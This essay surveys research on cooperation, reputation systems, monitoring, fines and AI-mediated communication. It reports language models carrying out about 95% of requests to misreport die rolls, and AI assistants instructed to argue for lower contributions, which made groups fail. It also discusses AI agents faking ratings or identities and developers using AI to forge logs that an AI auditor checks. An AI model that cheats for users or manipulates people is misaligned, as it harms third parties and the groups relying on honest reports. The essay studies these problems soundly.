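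These models are newer than the 21 in the earlier study, so better models do not necessarily judge as theory recommends. OpenAI and Google have since released stronger models, which may judge differently. The tested models' leniency is understandable, since halting punishes someone who did nothing wrong.

### Fake ratings and new names

In these models and experiments, real participants make the judgements and keep the same name. Online markets can't rely on either condition, because AI makes convincing fake reviews almost free to write and one operator can open thousands of accounts.

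Ratings can also become uninformative without any fraud. If a driver could lose their job over a three-star rating, a mildly disappointed passenger may give five stars out of kindness. Once nearly every driver has five stars, passengers can't tell good drivers from poor ones by their ratings. In the donation game, q would then be close to zero even though every player has a public rating.

Markets for AI agents already have a problem with fake ratings. ERC-8004 is a standard for registering agents and recording feedback about them in markets that anyone can join. According to *AgentValve* (2026), the standard explicitly warns of Sybil attacks, in which one operator poses as many participants. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) examined this feedback on several blockchains (public ledgers that no single company controls). On Ethereum, 81% of properly registered agents that offered a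 service had feedback that the researchers flagged as coming from fake identities. This was the highest share of any agent type there, which suggests that attackers concentrate on the agents customers are most likely to choose. On Base, another blockchain, the share was at least 94% for every agent type. These figures measure how widespread suspicious feedback is, but not how much it changed each agent's score.

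Cheats can also abandon a bad name and start again. *Tempting the Agent* (2026) describes an agent that can either keep earning from its good reputation or cheat once and rebuild under a new identity. Suppose a good name brings in an extra £10 a week, and a new identity costs £5 and takes eight weeks to build up. Cheating then costs the agent £85, so a customer can safely trust it with £50 but not with £500. The market could require a deposit or make reputations slower to earn, but both measures also burden honest newcomers.

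In the simulated second-hand market of *Agent Bazaar* (2026), one deceiver runs several seller accounts at once, each with its own reputation. If customers catch one account cheating, the deceiver can keep selling through the others.

One defence is to count only ratings backed by real money. In *Anduin*, Ramji, Zeng and colleagues (2026) studied 66 million payments involving AI agents, worth $6.1 million in total, or about 9 cents each. Their system rates a provider by tracing payments outwards from the providers a particular buyer already uses. If the trust passed along each link can't exceed the money paid along it, a thousand fake customers who praise a dishonest provider would add nothing to its rating unless they had paid providers the buyer uses. If they had paid those providers $3 in total, they could add at most $3 worth of trust.

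In simulations, manipulating the payment-based ratings seen by 813 buyers cost the equivalent of 20% of those buyers' total spending. Manipulating these ratings was about 23 times as hard as manipulating a standard system that recommends what similar customers liked. The researchers work for Circle, which issues digital dollars and so has an interest in ratings based on payments. Such ratings also favour established providers, since a new one has no payments to trace.

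This system gives different buyers different ratings of the same provider, much like the private opinions that make stern judging fail. Such disagreement matters less in a shop than in the donation game, because nobody condemns a customer for buying elsewhere, so customers don't need to agree on which sellers deserve to be refused. It would matter more in a village where neighbours judge each other for refusing to help.

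### Proof that a rater is a person

Another defence is proof of personhood, which shows that an account belongs to a human who has no other account, ideally without revealing who they are. A system might check passports, scan irises, hold meetings in person or ask existing members to vouch for new ones. A market could then let each person run many AI agents but count those agents' ratings as one.

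Each method leaves some people out or requires them to give something up. Many people have no passport, and nobody can replace an iris if someone steals the scan. Large systems also need very accurate checks. If a scanner wrongly matches two different people once in a million comparisons, a newcomer to a system with 10 million members would match about ten of them by mistake.

Verified people can also sell their ratings or let an AI agent write them. If people will rent out their accounts for £20 each, a hundred false ratings cost £2,000. That is too much to promote a £50 service, but not much for a supplier competing for a £100,000 contract. Proof of personhood makes fake ratings more expensive but doesn't prevent them, and it doesn't stop passengers from giving five stars out of kindness.

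A system that limits people to one identity also stops them from escaping an unfair reputation by starting again, so it would need to let them appeal against false ratings and let old offences expire. In Wei and colleagues' model, the populations at risk of collapse were those that gave people with bad reputations too little chance to recover.

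## Monitoring, punishment and who controls them

A bad reputation hurts free riders only if other people can withhold something from them, and people can't withhold a public good such as clean air. Free riders can still be fined, if someone identifies them and collects the fine. AI could make identifying them much cheaper. Experiments with people suggest that the results will depend heavily on who does the punishing.

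### When people punish each other

In *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, Fehr and Gächter (1999) had 112 students play a public goods game in groups of four. Each student had 20 tokens a round, and every token put into the group project paid each of the four members 0.4 tokens. In half the rounds, after contributing, players could see what each member had given and pay to reduce anyone's earnings. Taking away 10% cost the punisher 1 token, and taking away everything cost 30.

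| | Average gift without punishment | Average gift with punishment | Last round without | Last round with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same group for ten rounds | 7.5 | 17.0 | 3.2 | 18.2 |
| New group every round | 3.7 | 11.5 | 1.9 | 12.3 |

Students punished strangers they would almost certainly never meet again, which a purely selfish player would not do. In the fixed groups, someone who gave at least 14 tokens less than the others' average lost about two-thirds of that round's earnings.

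In other groups, members used punishment against the people who gave most. Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter (2008), in *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies*, ran a similar game with 1,120 students in 16 cities. With punishment available, average contributions ranged from 29% to 90% of the tokens across cities. In some cities, students were as harsh towards members who had matched or exceeded their own contributions as they were towards free riders. Revenge is a likely reason, because students who had just lost money to punishment then punished generous members more. They didn't know who had punished them, but generous members were the obvious suspects. This kind of punishment was more common in countries with weak rule of law and weak norms of civic cooperation. An app that let neighbours fine each other with one tap would also make revenge easier.

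Even when punishment raises contributions, it can leave everyone poorer, because the fine and the cost of imposing it both destroy money. Alsobay, Rand and colleagues (2025), in *Integrative Experiments Identify How Punishment Impacts Welfare in Public Goods Games*, tested 360 versions of the game on 7,100 people in groups of 2 to 20. In the first set of games, punishment raised contributions from 73% to 80% of players' money but cut their earnings from 71% to 63% of what full cooperation would have gained them. In a second set, punishment raised earnings from 63% to 81% in the best setting and cut them from 72% to 40% in the worst.

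The ability to chat predicted these differences far better than anything else. Punishment worked better when players could chat, perhaps because they could agree on what deserved it. The damage done by each coin spent on punishment hardly mattered. A tool that helps a group agree on its rules may therefore do more good than one that lets members punish each other more harshly.

Alsobay and colleagues also asked 53 academics and 500 members of the public to predict the results in new settings. None of them did better than a simple statistical model, and the academics did no better than the public. A community considering an enforcement tool should probably try it out rather than rely on forecasts, even from experts.

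### Paying for a police force

Punishing free riders is itself a public good. The punisher bears the burden and everybody benefits, so members are tempted to contribute to the project but leave the punishing to others. *Social learning promotes institutions for governing the commons* (Sigmund, De Silva and colleagues, 2011) models a way around this, in which members pay into a punishment fund before anyone has broken a rule, as taxpayers pay for a police force. Everyone can see who has paid, so the fund can also fine those who haven't. If members instead punish each other directly, nobody can tell who would shirk that duty until someone breaks a rule.

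In the long run, practically everyone in the simulated population paid into the fund if non-payers were fined, but only one-seventh did if they weren't. The fines worked only when people could opt out of the whole project. The model left out the punishment of generous members and didn't address who would control the fund.

Traulsen, Röhl and Milinski (2012), in *An economic experiment reveals that humans prefer pool punishment*, tested the idea with real money. In groups of five, each player could put 50 cents into a pot, which the researchers multiplied by 3.1 and shared out. Players could fine each other, pay 50 cents into a "police" fund, or do both. After ten rounds, players who contributed to the pot but not to punishment could also be fined. In the last ten of the 25 rounds, most members of a group paid for the police 87.5% of the time, and players almost stopped fining each other.

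This stability was expensive. Each player earns €1.05 a round if everyone contributes and nobody pays for police, but the police tax cuts that to €0.55. Although all five would be better off without the police, a player who alone stopped paying would save €0.50 and be fined €4. In this way, people can trap one another in an enforcement system that costs more than it needs to.

Traulsen and colleagues set the tax high to test whether people would give up income for stability. AI could make it much lower. If software could monitor 10,000 people for £1,000 a month, each would owe 10p a month. Someone would still have to start the fund. Sasaki, Uchida and Chen (2015) note in *Voluntary rewards mediate the evolution of pool punishment for maintaining public goods* that punishment funds rarely emerge in models of very large populations, because too many people leave others to contribute. In their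 model, a fund that rewards cooperation can get a punishment fund started and then disappears. A founding grant for a monitoring tool might also help a punishment fund get started.

### Watching fishing boats from space

Machines can already monitor fishing in the ocean, a real commons. Many large ships broadcast their position to avoid collisions, but captains can switch the signal off. Satellite radar can still detect these ships, and AI can pick out the fishing vessels in the images. In July 2025, the journal *Science* published two studies that used both position broadcasts and radar images to look for industrial fishing in marine protected areas.

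Raynor, Orofino and colleagues (2025) found very little industrial fishing in fully and highly protected marine areas (*Little-to-no industrial fishing occurs in fully and highly protected marine areas*). Seguin, Le Manach and colleagues (2025) found industrial fishing in almost half of the areas they studied (*Global patterns and drivers of untracked industrial fishing*). The table also draws on UC Santa Barbara's *Satellites show that strictly protected marine areas exclude industrial fishing*.

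| | Raynor and colleagues | Seguin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Areas | 1,380 that ban industrial fishing | More than 3,000 on coasts, many of which allow it |
| Period | 2017–2021 | 2022–2024 |
| Main result | One fishing vessel per 20,000 km², a ninth of the density in unprotected coastal waters | Industrial fishing in 47% of areas |
| Share of vessels seen by radar but missing from public tracking | Almost 90% | 67% |

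The two studies' main results conflict less than they seem to, because one study covered only areas with a legal ban. Both show that public tracking alone misses most of the vessels that radar detects.

Radar also has gaps. Seguin and Mouillot, in *Most industrial fishing in marine protected areas goes unmonitored*, explain that radar can't detect boats shorter than 15 metres and misses many between 15 and 30 metres. The images also cover little of the high seas. A vessel detected in a protected area may be passing through rather than fishing, although areas with more radar detections also tended to have more hours of known fishing.

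### From a sighting to a penalty

Neither study shows that monitoring or bans kept the boats away. In *We tracked illegal fishing in marine protected areas*, Raynor says the bans may be well enforced or may cover places where few people fished anyway. Seguin and Mouillot favour the second explanation. In their data, an area's location explained the absence of industrial fishing better than its level of protection did, and they suspect governments of choosing unproductive waters to meet conservation targets more easily.

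Better evidence would come from the same waters before and after monitoring began, compared with similar waters that had none. Raynor reports that signs of illegal fishing around Costa Rica's Cocos Island fell substantially after the authorities introduced satellite and radar tracking. Without a comparison site, it is hard to tell how much of the fall tracking caused.

A case from Gabon shows that enforcement takes more than detection. allAfrica's *Illegal Fishing Is Thriving in African Waters* (2026) reports that in July 2026 a patrol boat intercepted three trawlers without valid licences in a reserve that bans trawling. Analysts at Global Fishing Watch, a non-profit organisation, had used satellite data to work out where the patrol should look. Gabon still needed the trawling ban, a patrol boat and a crew with the power to stop the trawlers.

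Suppose an illegal trip earns £50,000 and the fine is £500,000. The trip is profitable on average if the chance of a fine is below 10%. If satellites raise the chance of detection from 10% to 90%, but patrols reach only one in 20 of the vessels detected, the chance of a fine rises from 0.5% to 4.5%. That is nine times higher but still too low to deter anyone who cares only about money. In that case, buying a second patrol boat might be more useful than improving the AI.

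The law can also hinder monitoring and punishment. An analysis of the rules of almost 10,000 marine protected areas found widespread uncertainty about how satellite monitoring fits into existing law (reported in Heath, 2026, *Legal barriers are restricting satellite monitoring of the world's oceans, study finds*). A government that wants to fine captains on satellite evidence may have to change its laws first.

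### Checking a rival's secret records

Satellites can track trawlers, but the evidence that a company has kept a promise is often in its private files. Forethought's confidential monitoring, in which an AI auditor reads those files, is meant for such cases.

Suppose two rival AI developers each want more time for safety work and would slow down if the other did. They agree that for six months neither will train a model using more than 10²⁷ calculations. Each fears that the other will cheat, but neither will open its records, because they would reveal its methods. With an AI auditor, the pact might work like this:

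1. The developers agree on the questions, such as whether any training run has passed the limit, and on the auditor's exact program.
2. Each developer gives the auditor its training logs, electricity bills and chip purchases. The auditor asks for anything that seems to be missing.
3. The auditor answers yes or no. It also reports whether it had good access and whether anyone tried to mislead it.
4. The auditor deletes the records.

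The developers need to know that the auditor is running the program they agreed on. Secure hardware can provide a signed statement identifying the program it is running and keep even the machine's owner from seeing the data. The developers would then have to trust the hardware and its manufacturer. Forethought suggests studying how to show two parties exactly what code is running on a computer in the room with them.

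The records must also be complete, since even an honest auditor can be wrong if it doesn't know about a data centre. It doesn't have to find every chip, though. If one chip performs 10¹⁵ useful calculations a second, a developer would need about 64,000 hidden chips to break the limit within six months. If the auditor can account for all but 10,000 of a developer's chips, those 10,000 could do only about 16% of the calculations needed to break the limit in that time. But the developer might rent chips abroad or use AI to write false logs. Forethought therefore proposes building auditors that can recognise a faked environment, and imagines that robots might one day inspect offices and interview staff.

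Even one-word answers can reveal secrets if a rival is allowed to keep asking questions. The rival could ask whether the largest run is above or below a chosen size, halving the range each time, and after ten questions narrow the size to 1/1,024 of the original range. The developers should therefore fix the questions in advance.

Forethought thinks the most useful versions need to be very reliable because of the risk of mistakes. Suppose the auditor checks each developer every week and wrongly reports a breach in 1% of checks. Over 26 weeks, the chance of at least one false alarm is 41%, and a single one could end the pact. If the developers acted only when two independent auditors agreed, the chance would fall to about 0.5%. But a developer that cheated would then have to fool only one auditor, and auditors built on similar models might make the same mistakes.

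The auditor also can't punish anyone. In a pact between two developers, if the auditor finds that one has broken it, the other can resume training, and fear of that may be enough to keep both honest. In a pact between twenty, one developer's cheating could end the whole agreement. The developers could put money into escrow, but a deposit of £1 billion won't stop a company that expects to make £10 billion by cheating.

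Developers who agree to train more slowly also agree to compete less. If the auditor's answers also went to a regulator, the developers would find it harder to use the agreement against their customers. Forethought doubts that commercial demand alone will pay for confidential monitoring, because such monitoring may need a large initial investment and many of its benefits go to the public.

### When a fine becomes a price

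A badly chosen fine can increase the behaviour it is meant to deter. Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini's *A Fine Is a Price* (2000) reports a study of ten day-care centres in Haifa where some parents were collecting their children late. Six of the centres introduced a small fine. Late collections roughly doubled and stayed high after the centres dropped the fine. Parents who had felt guilty about making a teacher wait apparently came to see lateness as a service they could buy.

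AI monitoring could bring fines into many more parts of life. A housing association that now relies on neighbours to be considerate could charge 50p for every minute of loud music. Forethought worries that automated enforcement will make people more selfish, and these fines could have that effect because residents who pay may feel that they owe their neighbours nothing more.

Fines don't always have this effect. In Fehr and Gächter's experiment with fixed groups, some groups played ten rounds with punishment and then ten without, while others did the reverse. In the rounds without punishment, players who had already played with it gave about 7.4 tokens a round, compared with about 7.6 for those who had not. Earlier punishment seems to have done no lasting harm to goodwill, although with only ten groups a modest effect would be easy to miss.

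One difference is that these players faced heavy losses imposed by people they had let down, while the parents faced a small standard charge. A fine smaller than the gain from an offence doesn't deter selfish people and may make considerate people think the offence is acceptable. Some rules may work better without a fine. Herrmann and colleagues cite evidence that a mere sign of disapproval can lead people who give little to give more. A monitoring tool could send a private message about a first lapse and reserve serious fines for people who ignore it.

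### A ruler's promise

Whoever runs a monitoring system learns about everyone else and may be able to use that information for other purposes. Customers can sue a company that does this, but people whose government does it have to rely on courts that the government may control.

In *Why Not a Political Coase Theorem?* (2003), Daron Acemoglu asks why rulers and citizens so often end up with bad policies if bargaining can produce efficient deals between neighbours. He answers that nobody can enforce the state's own promises the way the state enforces private contracts.

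Suppose farmers produce £100 of grain a year and the ruler takes £30. A canal would cost the farmers £20 a year and raise their output to £200. If the ruler promises to take only £60, the farmers would keep £120 after paying for the canal, instead of £70, and the ruler's income would double. But once the canal exists, the ruler can take £150 and leave them with £30. Farmers who expect this won't build it. Better communication doesn't help, because both sides already understand the deal.

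A monitoring network can make the ruler's promise even harder to believe. If the farmers let the state install sensors to share out water, the state can also see how much grain there is to tax. Krier hopes that public records would discourage broken promises. They might where voters can remove a government, but elsewhere they may have no effect.

Designers can offer stronger protection than a promise not to misuse data by limiting what the monitor collects. A state can't misuse data it never received, so a sensor might report only whether a farm has exceeded its water quota. Designers could also require three of five keys to open the full records, with the keys held by separate bodies such as the farmers' association and a court. This would protect well against a corrupt official, but much less well against a ruler who can change the law or arrest the keyholders. It is therefore likely to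 work best in places that already restrain their rulers. Software alone can't satisfy Ostrom's principle that monitors should answer to the people they monitor.

### Scoring citizens

China's social credit system is the usual example of what might go wrong. Researchers have found that it is a patchwork of court blacklists, company records and local schemes, only some of which give people points. Press reports have often wrongly described it as a single national score for every citizen. Blacklisting people who refuse to pay court judgments is close to the kind of enforcement that helps strangers trade.

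Some local rules went further, such as those in Suining county, which began scoring residents in 2010. The county deducted points for drunk driving and unpaid loans, but also for crowding around government offices to press a complaint. Someone who sees only the total score may be unable to tell a protester from a person who hasn't repaid a loan.

Many Chinese citizens nevertheless approve of social credit, including about 80% of the 2,209 people in a 2018 online survey by the political scientist Genia Kostka. In *Information Control and Public Support for Social Credit Systems in China* (2022), Xu, Kostka and Cao tested whether this support depended on what people knew. Students who were told that the system could be used for repression supported it significantly less, while telling students that it helped to maintain social order did not increase support. Some of the approval therefore depends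 on people not knowing about the risk of repression.

This research covers rules and attitudes more than how often officials use scores against critics. A score lets a state punish dissent more quietly, through a refused loan or a lost discount, though a state can also punish dissent without one. A safer design would keep each record separate, publish the reasons for every entry and let people appeal to someone other than the agency that made it. A lender could then see an unpaid debt without learning that the borrower had joined a protest.

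### Trust and its substitutes

Some tools help people find out whom they can trust, for instance by letting neighbours talk or showing who has kept past promises. Others, such as escrow and enforced contracts, make trust unnecessary.

Rao (2025), in *Beyond Szabo Scaling*, criticises the habit of always preferring the second kind. He traces it to Nick Szabo, an early theorist of digital money, whose approach he sums up as solving every problem with as little trust between people as possible. Rao accepts that this is sometimes right, but thinks it assumes the worst of strangers and ignores what people can do with a little trust. For example, two strangers who like the same song might dance together for an evening without a contract. He also argues that achievements such as jet engines and space rockets required far more trust than such a design would allow. Because the essay offers sketches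 and examples instead of measurements, it gives a reason to study weak trust but doesn't prove what weak trust can do.

A tool that makes trust unnecessary can stop people from learning about each other. If a fine is certain and larger than the gain from free riding, both kind and selfish people contribute, and nobody can tell them apart. This becomes a problem if the tool breaks down or its owner raises the price, because members then don't know which neighbours they can rely on.

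Fehr and Gächter's experiment suggests how fast cooperation can disappear. In four of their groups, the average contribution had reached 18.1 tokens by the tenth round with punishment. Contributions fell in the first round after the researchers removed punishment, and after ten rounds without it the average was 3.6. Groups that had not yet played with punishment averaged 3.0 at the same point, so the earlier cooperation had almost no lasting effect on contributions.

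To prepare for this, a village that installs automatic gates to share its water could let them enforce the rota only in dry months and leave people to keep to it themselves when water is plentiful. Some would take more than their share, but the loss would be small and their neighbours would find out who they were before the next drought.

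## What AI-mediated communication does to trust between people

Neighbours learn whom they can rely on partly by talking to each other. Experimenters have known since the late 1950s that people in social dilemmas cooperate more when they can talk. AI can now summarise what people say, write messages for them or advise them before they reply, and each use may affect trust differently.

### How much talking helps

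Balliet (2010), in *Communication and Cooperation in Social Dilemmas*, combined 45 experimental results and found that communication raised cooperation by an average of 1.01 standard deviations. If levels of cooperation follow a bell curve, the average person who could communicate cooperated more than about 84% of those who could not. Face-to-face discussion had a much larger effect (1.21) than written messages (0.46). Most AI tools work with text, the form with the weaker effect.

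Communication helped more in larger groups, although laboratory groups are rarely close to the size of a town. *Institutions and cooperation*, a later meta-analysis covering six decades of research, compared nine features of social dilemmas and found that communication and sanctions raised cooperation most. Evidence that group size itself matters was inconsistent. In stag hunts, however, *The effect of group size and cheap talk* (Feltovich and Grossman, 2013) found that larger groups coordinated less often. The content of players' messages also mattered more than whether they could send messages.

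*The path to cooperative action during group social dilemmas* (Pavitt, 2018) reviews why talking helps groups cooperate. Talking can make people feel part of a group, remind them of norms about fairness and returning favours, and help them judge whom to trust. A tool that passes on only the terms of a deal may do none of this.

### How the Habermas Machine writes a group statement

The best-known attempt to help groups talk through AI is Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine, named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. It looks for a statement that people with different views can all support:

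1. Each member writes a short opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
2. A language model drafts many candidate statements, for example 32.
3. Another model uses each member's opinion to predict how that member would rank the candidates.
4. The system combines the predicted rankings, as in an election, and shows the group the winners.
5. Members rank these statements and write criticisms of the one that comes top.
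6. The system uses the criticisms to produce revised statements. Members rank those too, then choose between the original winner and the revised one.

The simulated election favours compromises. Suppose two of five members want to lower the voting age, two want to keep it at 18, and the fifth wants to lower it only for local elections. If the other four all rank the local-elections statement second, it beats each alternative three votes to two, although only one person ranks it first.

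Tessler et al. (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested the system in experiments with 5,734 participants in Britain. People rated its statements as clearer, more informative and less biased than those of human mediators. Groups were also less divided afterwards, which did not happen when people only shared their opinions with each other. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports that just over 56% preferred the AI statements to those of human mediators, a small margin. The system had a clearer advantage in speed, taking seconds while human mediators took several minutes.

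In a follow-up essay, *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026), Tessler and others note that the first statements reflected majority and minority views in proportion to how many people held them. After members added their criticisms, the revised statements gave minority views more than proportional weight.

### From five people to thousands

The groups had no more than five members, so a human mediator could have managed them. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation* warns that a statement written to please thousands might be short and bland, and that people would struggle to check whether the AI had invented some of the opinions behind it. The essay proposes seating 1,000 residents at 100 virtual tables of ten. The system would find a statement for each table, then one for each cluster of ten tables, and finally one for all ten clusters.

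Residents could then check their own table's statement, much as farmers on a ditch can check what their representative tells the river council. But if one person at each of the 100 tables holds the same unpopular view, it could be left out of every statement before anyone noticed that 100 people shared it.

*Habermolt* (2026) points out that however fast the mediator is, people still have to read, write and come back as the discussion develops, so it proposes AI representatives that deliberate for them. This would save time, but people who send a representative learn less about one another.

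*The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) describes a study in which people were less willing to join a deliberation if AI ran it, especially if they were already sceptical of AI. The study did not test what such a system produces. On a Stanford University platform, participants rated AI-run discussions about as highly as human-run ones, so some of the reluctance might fade with experience.

Critics have also questioned the goal of consensus. According to *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs*, the philosopher Volpe objects that Habermas himself did not think discussion should be steered towards agreement. Palomo Hernández argues that the designers' choices build in a particular idea of what deliberation is for. Much can depend on these choices. In an earlier version of the system, for example, the designers tried both weighing everyone's preferences equally and considering only the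 most dissatisfied member.

*Computation and Deliberation*, in Communications of the ACM, argues that AI should strengthen the human relationships in democratic discussion. Members of the Habermas Machine's groups never dealt with each other directly, which may have made them more candid but gave them little chance to build trust. Tessler and others accept that a policy with wide support may still fail if the people who have to carry it out don't trust each other.

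Polis, an older online tool, handles large groups by asking less of each person. Participants submit short statements and vote on other people's. The software then groups people who vote alike and shows which statements divide the groups and which have support across them. Unlike the Habermas Machine, which writes a new compromise, Polis finds points of agreement among statements that people wrote themselves. This makes its results easier to check, but votes on short statements reveal little about people's reasons, and Polis can't find a compromise that nobody has submitted.

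### Agreeing with a statement and paying for a shared good

People can approve a statement without acting on it. All ten towns around the polluted lake might sincerely agree that every town should clean up its waste, but each would still do better by not cleaning up its own. A shared statement may be enough in a stag hunt, but in a social dilemma people must also feel bound by it or face a penalty for ignoring it. Tessler et al. measured opinions and approval, so their results don't show whether the groups would have contributed more to a shared good.

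In *AI Persuasive Framing in Collective Dilemmas*, Møller, Galdeman and colleagues (2026) tested AI with money at stake. They recruited 1,283 people to play a five-round game, mostly in groups of five. In each round, every player had 10 tokens, and the group had to contribute an average of 6 each to prevent a fictional flood. If it fell short, there was an 80% chance that everyone would lose the tokens they had kept.

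Players could not talk to each other, but in some groups each player chatted with an AI assistant for at least 30 seconds before making a final choice. The assistant urged players to give either more or less, sometimes with arguments tailored to how they liked to share money.

| What players received | Successful rounds out of 5 | Average contribution | Average bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3.75 | 6.30 | $0.68 |
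| A fixed message urging them to give more | 3.76 | 6.35 | $0.70 |
| AI urging them to give more | 4.29 | 6.62 | $0.72 |
| The same, with tailored arguments | 4.20 | 6.57 | $0.71 |
| AI urging them to give less | 2.54 | 5.62 | $0.54 |
| The same, with tailored arguments | 2.04 | 5.41 | $0.49 |

The cooperative assistant helped, but its effect faded after the first few rounds. The selfish assistant had a larger effect that lasted throughout the game, and it left the people it advised poorer. Contributions had averaged only slightly more than the 6 tokens needed, so a small drop was enough to make many groups fail.

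The difference between the two assistants may be partly due to the experiment's design. Groups without an assistant succeeded in three-quarters of rounds, which left more room for harm than for improvement. The selfish assistant also asked for bigger changes, typically 2 to 3 tokens less, while the cooperative one asked for about 1 token more. Even so, whoever controls such an assistant could switch it between the two purposes by rewriting its instructions.

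### When other people might be using AI

AI can affect cooperation even among people who don't use it. In *Cooperation and Coordination When Others May Use AI*, Atella-Suri and Kube (2026) ran a one-round online public goods game in groups of four. Each player had 20 tokens, and every token contributed paid each member 0.4.

The main comparison involved 161 people who were not allowed to use AI. About half knew that the same ban applied to everyone in their group, and they contributed an average of 9.53 tokens. The rest knew that some members might be getting help from AI and contributed 7.39, or 22% less. In the planned test, a difference this large would occur by chance about 4% of the time, so the result needs repeating.

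The same people then played a game that resembles a stag hunt. Each member of a group of four could put up to 20 hours into a joint project. The project paid every member 1.6 coins for each hour given by whoever gave least, and members kept one coin for each hour they held back. If all four gave 20 hours, each earned 32 coins, compared with 20 if nobody gave any. People put in 10.4 hours when others might be using AI and 12.6 when nobody could use it. Atella-Suri and Kube had expected AI to help, since it might point players towards the best outcome.

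People rated their closeness to group members who might be using AI at 5.0 on an 11-point scale, compared with 6.2 when nobody could use it. In the public goods game, they also thought others would consider smaller contributions appropriate. But most remained willing to give more if others did, so the damage might be reversible in a longer game where people could see what others contributed.

People may also have given less out of resentment, since those who knew that others might be using AI also knew that they were under a stricter rule, which may have seemed unfair. Earlier work by Dvorak and others, cited by Atella-Suri and Kube, found that trust and cooperation fell when people knew that AI had made their partner's decision, but not when they were unsure. It is therefore not yet clear whether suspicion alone is enough to reduce cooperation.

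Some suspicion would have been reasonable. When Atella-Suri and Kube asked ChatGPT 5.3 Instant for advice on the public goods game, it recommended contributing nothing in 95 of 100 attempts. Gemini 3 Fast recommended contributing nothing in 43 attempts and everything in 54. If all members of a group knew they were getting the same cooperative advice, they might have less reason to be suspicious.

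### Letting a machine do the lying

People may also be less honest when they act through AI. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, asked people to roll a die ten times in private and report each result. They earned as many cents as the number they reported, so they could earn more by lying. Some reported the numbers themselves, while others gave instructions to a program that reported for them.

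| How people reported their rolls | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| Reported them personally | 95% |
| Told the program what to report for each possible roll | About 75% |
| Chose example data to train the program | About 50% |
| Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

People cheated most when they could ask for profit without stating the lie. Telling an AI agent to "get me the best deal" gives the user a similar excuse. A housing association compensating residents for building noise would probably get more honest claims if it asked each resident to state their loss in pounds than if it let them tell an agent to maximise their compensation.

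When people wrote instructions in ordinary language, about a quarter asked for some cheating in the die game, and they asked machines no more often than they asked other people. Human agents followed only about 25–40% of requests to cheat as much as possible in the die game and a similar test involving taxes, even though refusing cost them money. Language models followed about 95% of such requests in the die game and 60% in the tax test.

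The models tested were GPT-4, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3, all old by late 2026, so current models may refuse dishonest requests more often. Köbis and colleagues reduced compliance with such requests most by adding an explicit ban on misreporting to the user's own instructions. General reminders about honesty worked less well. A group using AI delegates could add such a ban to every member's instructions, provided members couldn't remove it.

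### Why messages lose information when they become free

Even honest messages become less useful when anyone can produce them without effort. A council that receives 1,000 handwritten objections to a new road learns that 1,000 people cared enough to write. If AI can write an objection in a second, the council learns much less from the same number of letters.

Suppose one job applicant in five is good at the job, and a careful letter improves an applicant's chances by an amount worth £20. Writing one takes effort worth £10 for a good applicant, who quickly understands the task, and £30 for a weak one. Only good applicants then write careful letters, so an employer who receives one knows that the applicant is good. If AI cuts the effort to £1 for everybody, weak applicants will send careful letters too. The chance that a careful letter comes from a good applicant is then one in five, which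 is what the employer would have guessed without any letter.

*Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) studied applications for coding jobs on Freelancer.com. Before language models became widely available, an application tailored one standard deviation better improved a worker's chances as much as bidding $26 less, when most bids were between $30 and $250. Workers had also spent longer on the better-tailored applications, and those who spent longer were more likely to finish the job.

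After language models spread, employers were willing to pay much less for workers who tailored their application letters to the job, and tailoring no longer predicted whether a worker would finish the job. Among letters written with the job site's AI tool, the better-tailored ones took less time to write. The average number of applications per job also rose from 29 to 63.

Galdin and Silbert then simulated a market in which applications revealed nothing about ability. Employers hired workers from the top fifth 19% less often and workers from the bottom fifth 14% more often. Average wages fell by 5%, but the total gains to workers and employers fell by only 1%, partly because workers no longer spent time writing. The best workers lost much more because they could no longer prove their ability.

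A real change on the same website had milder effects. *Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2025) examined the launch of the site's AI writing tool in April 2023. The link between a tailored letter and a reply from the employer weakened by 52%, and employers paid more attention to workers' reputation scores. But the paper found no change in overall hiring, wages or the share of jobs completed over the following five months. Employers may have replaced most of the information they had got from letters, or the harm may take longer to appear.

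Job applicants' letters could keep some value if employers knew which ones people had written themselves, but in practice employers usually can't tell. In the experiments in *Labor market signals* (2026), AI improved weaker applicants' letters most but did not get applicants more interviews. Recruiters who learned that applicants were using AI placed more value on high-quality letters written by people.

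### Interviews and records as replacements

If letters no longer show which applicants are good, employers can look for evidence that is harder to produce. Jabarian and Henkel, in *Voice AI in Firms*, randomly assigned applicants for real jobs to be interviewed by a human recruiter or an AI voice agent. Human recruiters made the final decisions in both cases. Applicants interviewed by AI were 12% more likely to get an offer. According to *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), 18% more of them started the job and stayed at least a month, which suggests that employers were not simply hiring less suitable people.

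AI interviews can evidently produce useful information about applicants. But the trial compared two kinds of interview, so it can't show how well an interview makes up for an uninformative letter. It also involved only one recruitment company and one type of job, and some applicants refused to talk to the AI or had technical problems.

Interviews may also be informative because they take effort. In the experiments described in *Better Together* (2025), an AI interview took 30 to 40 minutes, and only about a quarter of invited applicants completed one. Those who did may have wanted the job more. If AI agents learn to do interviews for applicants, completing one will no longer indicate this either.

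Verified records of past work are harder to produce on demand, but fake reviews can corrupt them, and the records favour established workers over newcomers. Galdin and Silbert estimate that reputation and other visible characteristics explained only about 3% of the differences in ability among the coders they studied. If that is typical, records will be a poor substitute for a letter that took effort to write. A trial task could help newcomers more, as long as employers watched them do it or allowed everyone to use AI.

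### Which uses have raised cooperation

In tests with money at stake, AI briefly raised contributions when it urged every member to help reach the group's target. Contributions fell when AI urged members to give less, and when people thought others might be getting private advice from AI. The Habermas Machine brought people's opinions closer together, but its effect on contributions is unknown. Delegating to AI made people less honest, which would make it harder for a group to trust its members' reports.

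Tools that a whole group uses openly for a common purpose therefore seem more promising. For groups small enough to meet, though, the evidence for face-to-face conversation is still much stronger.

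## Which groups gain when coordination becomes cheap

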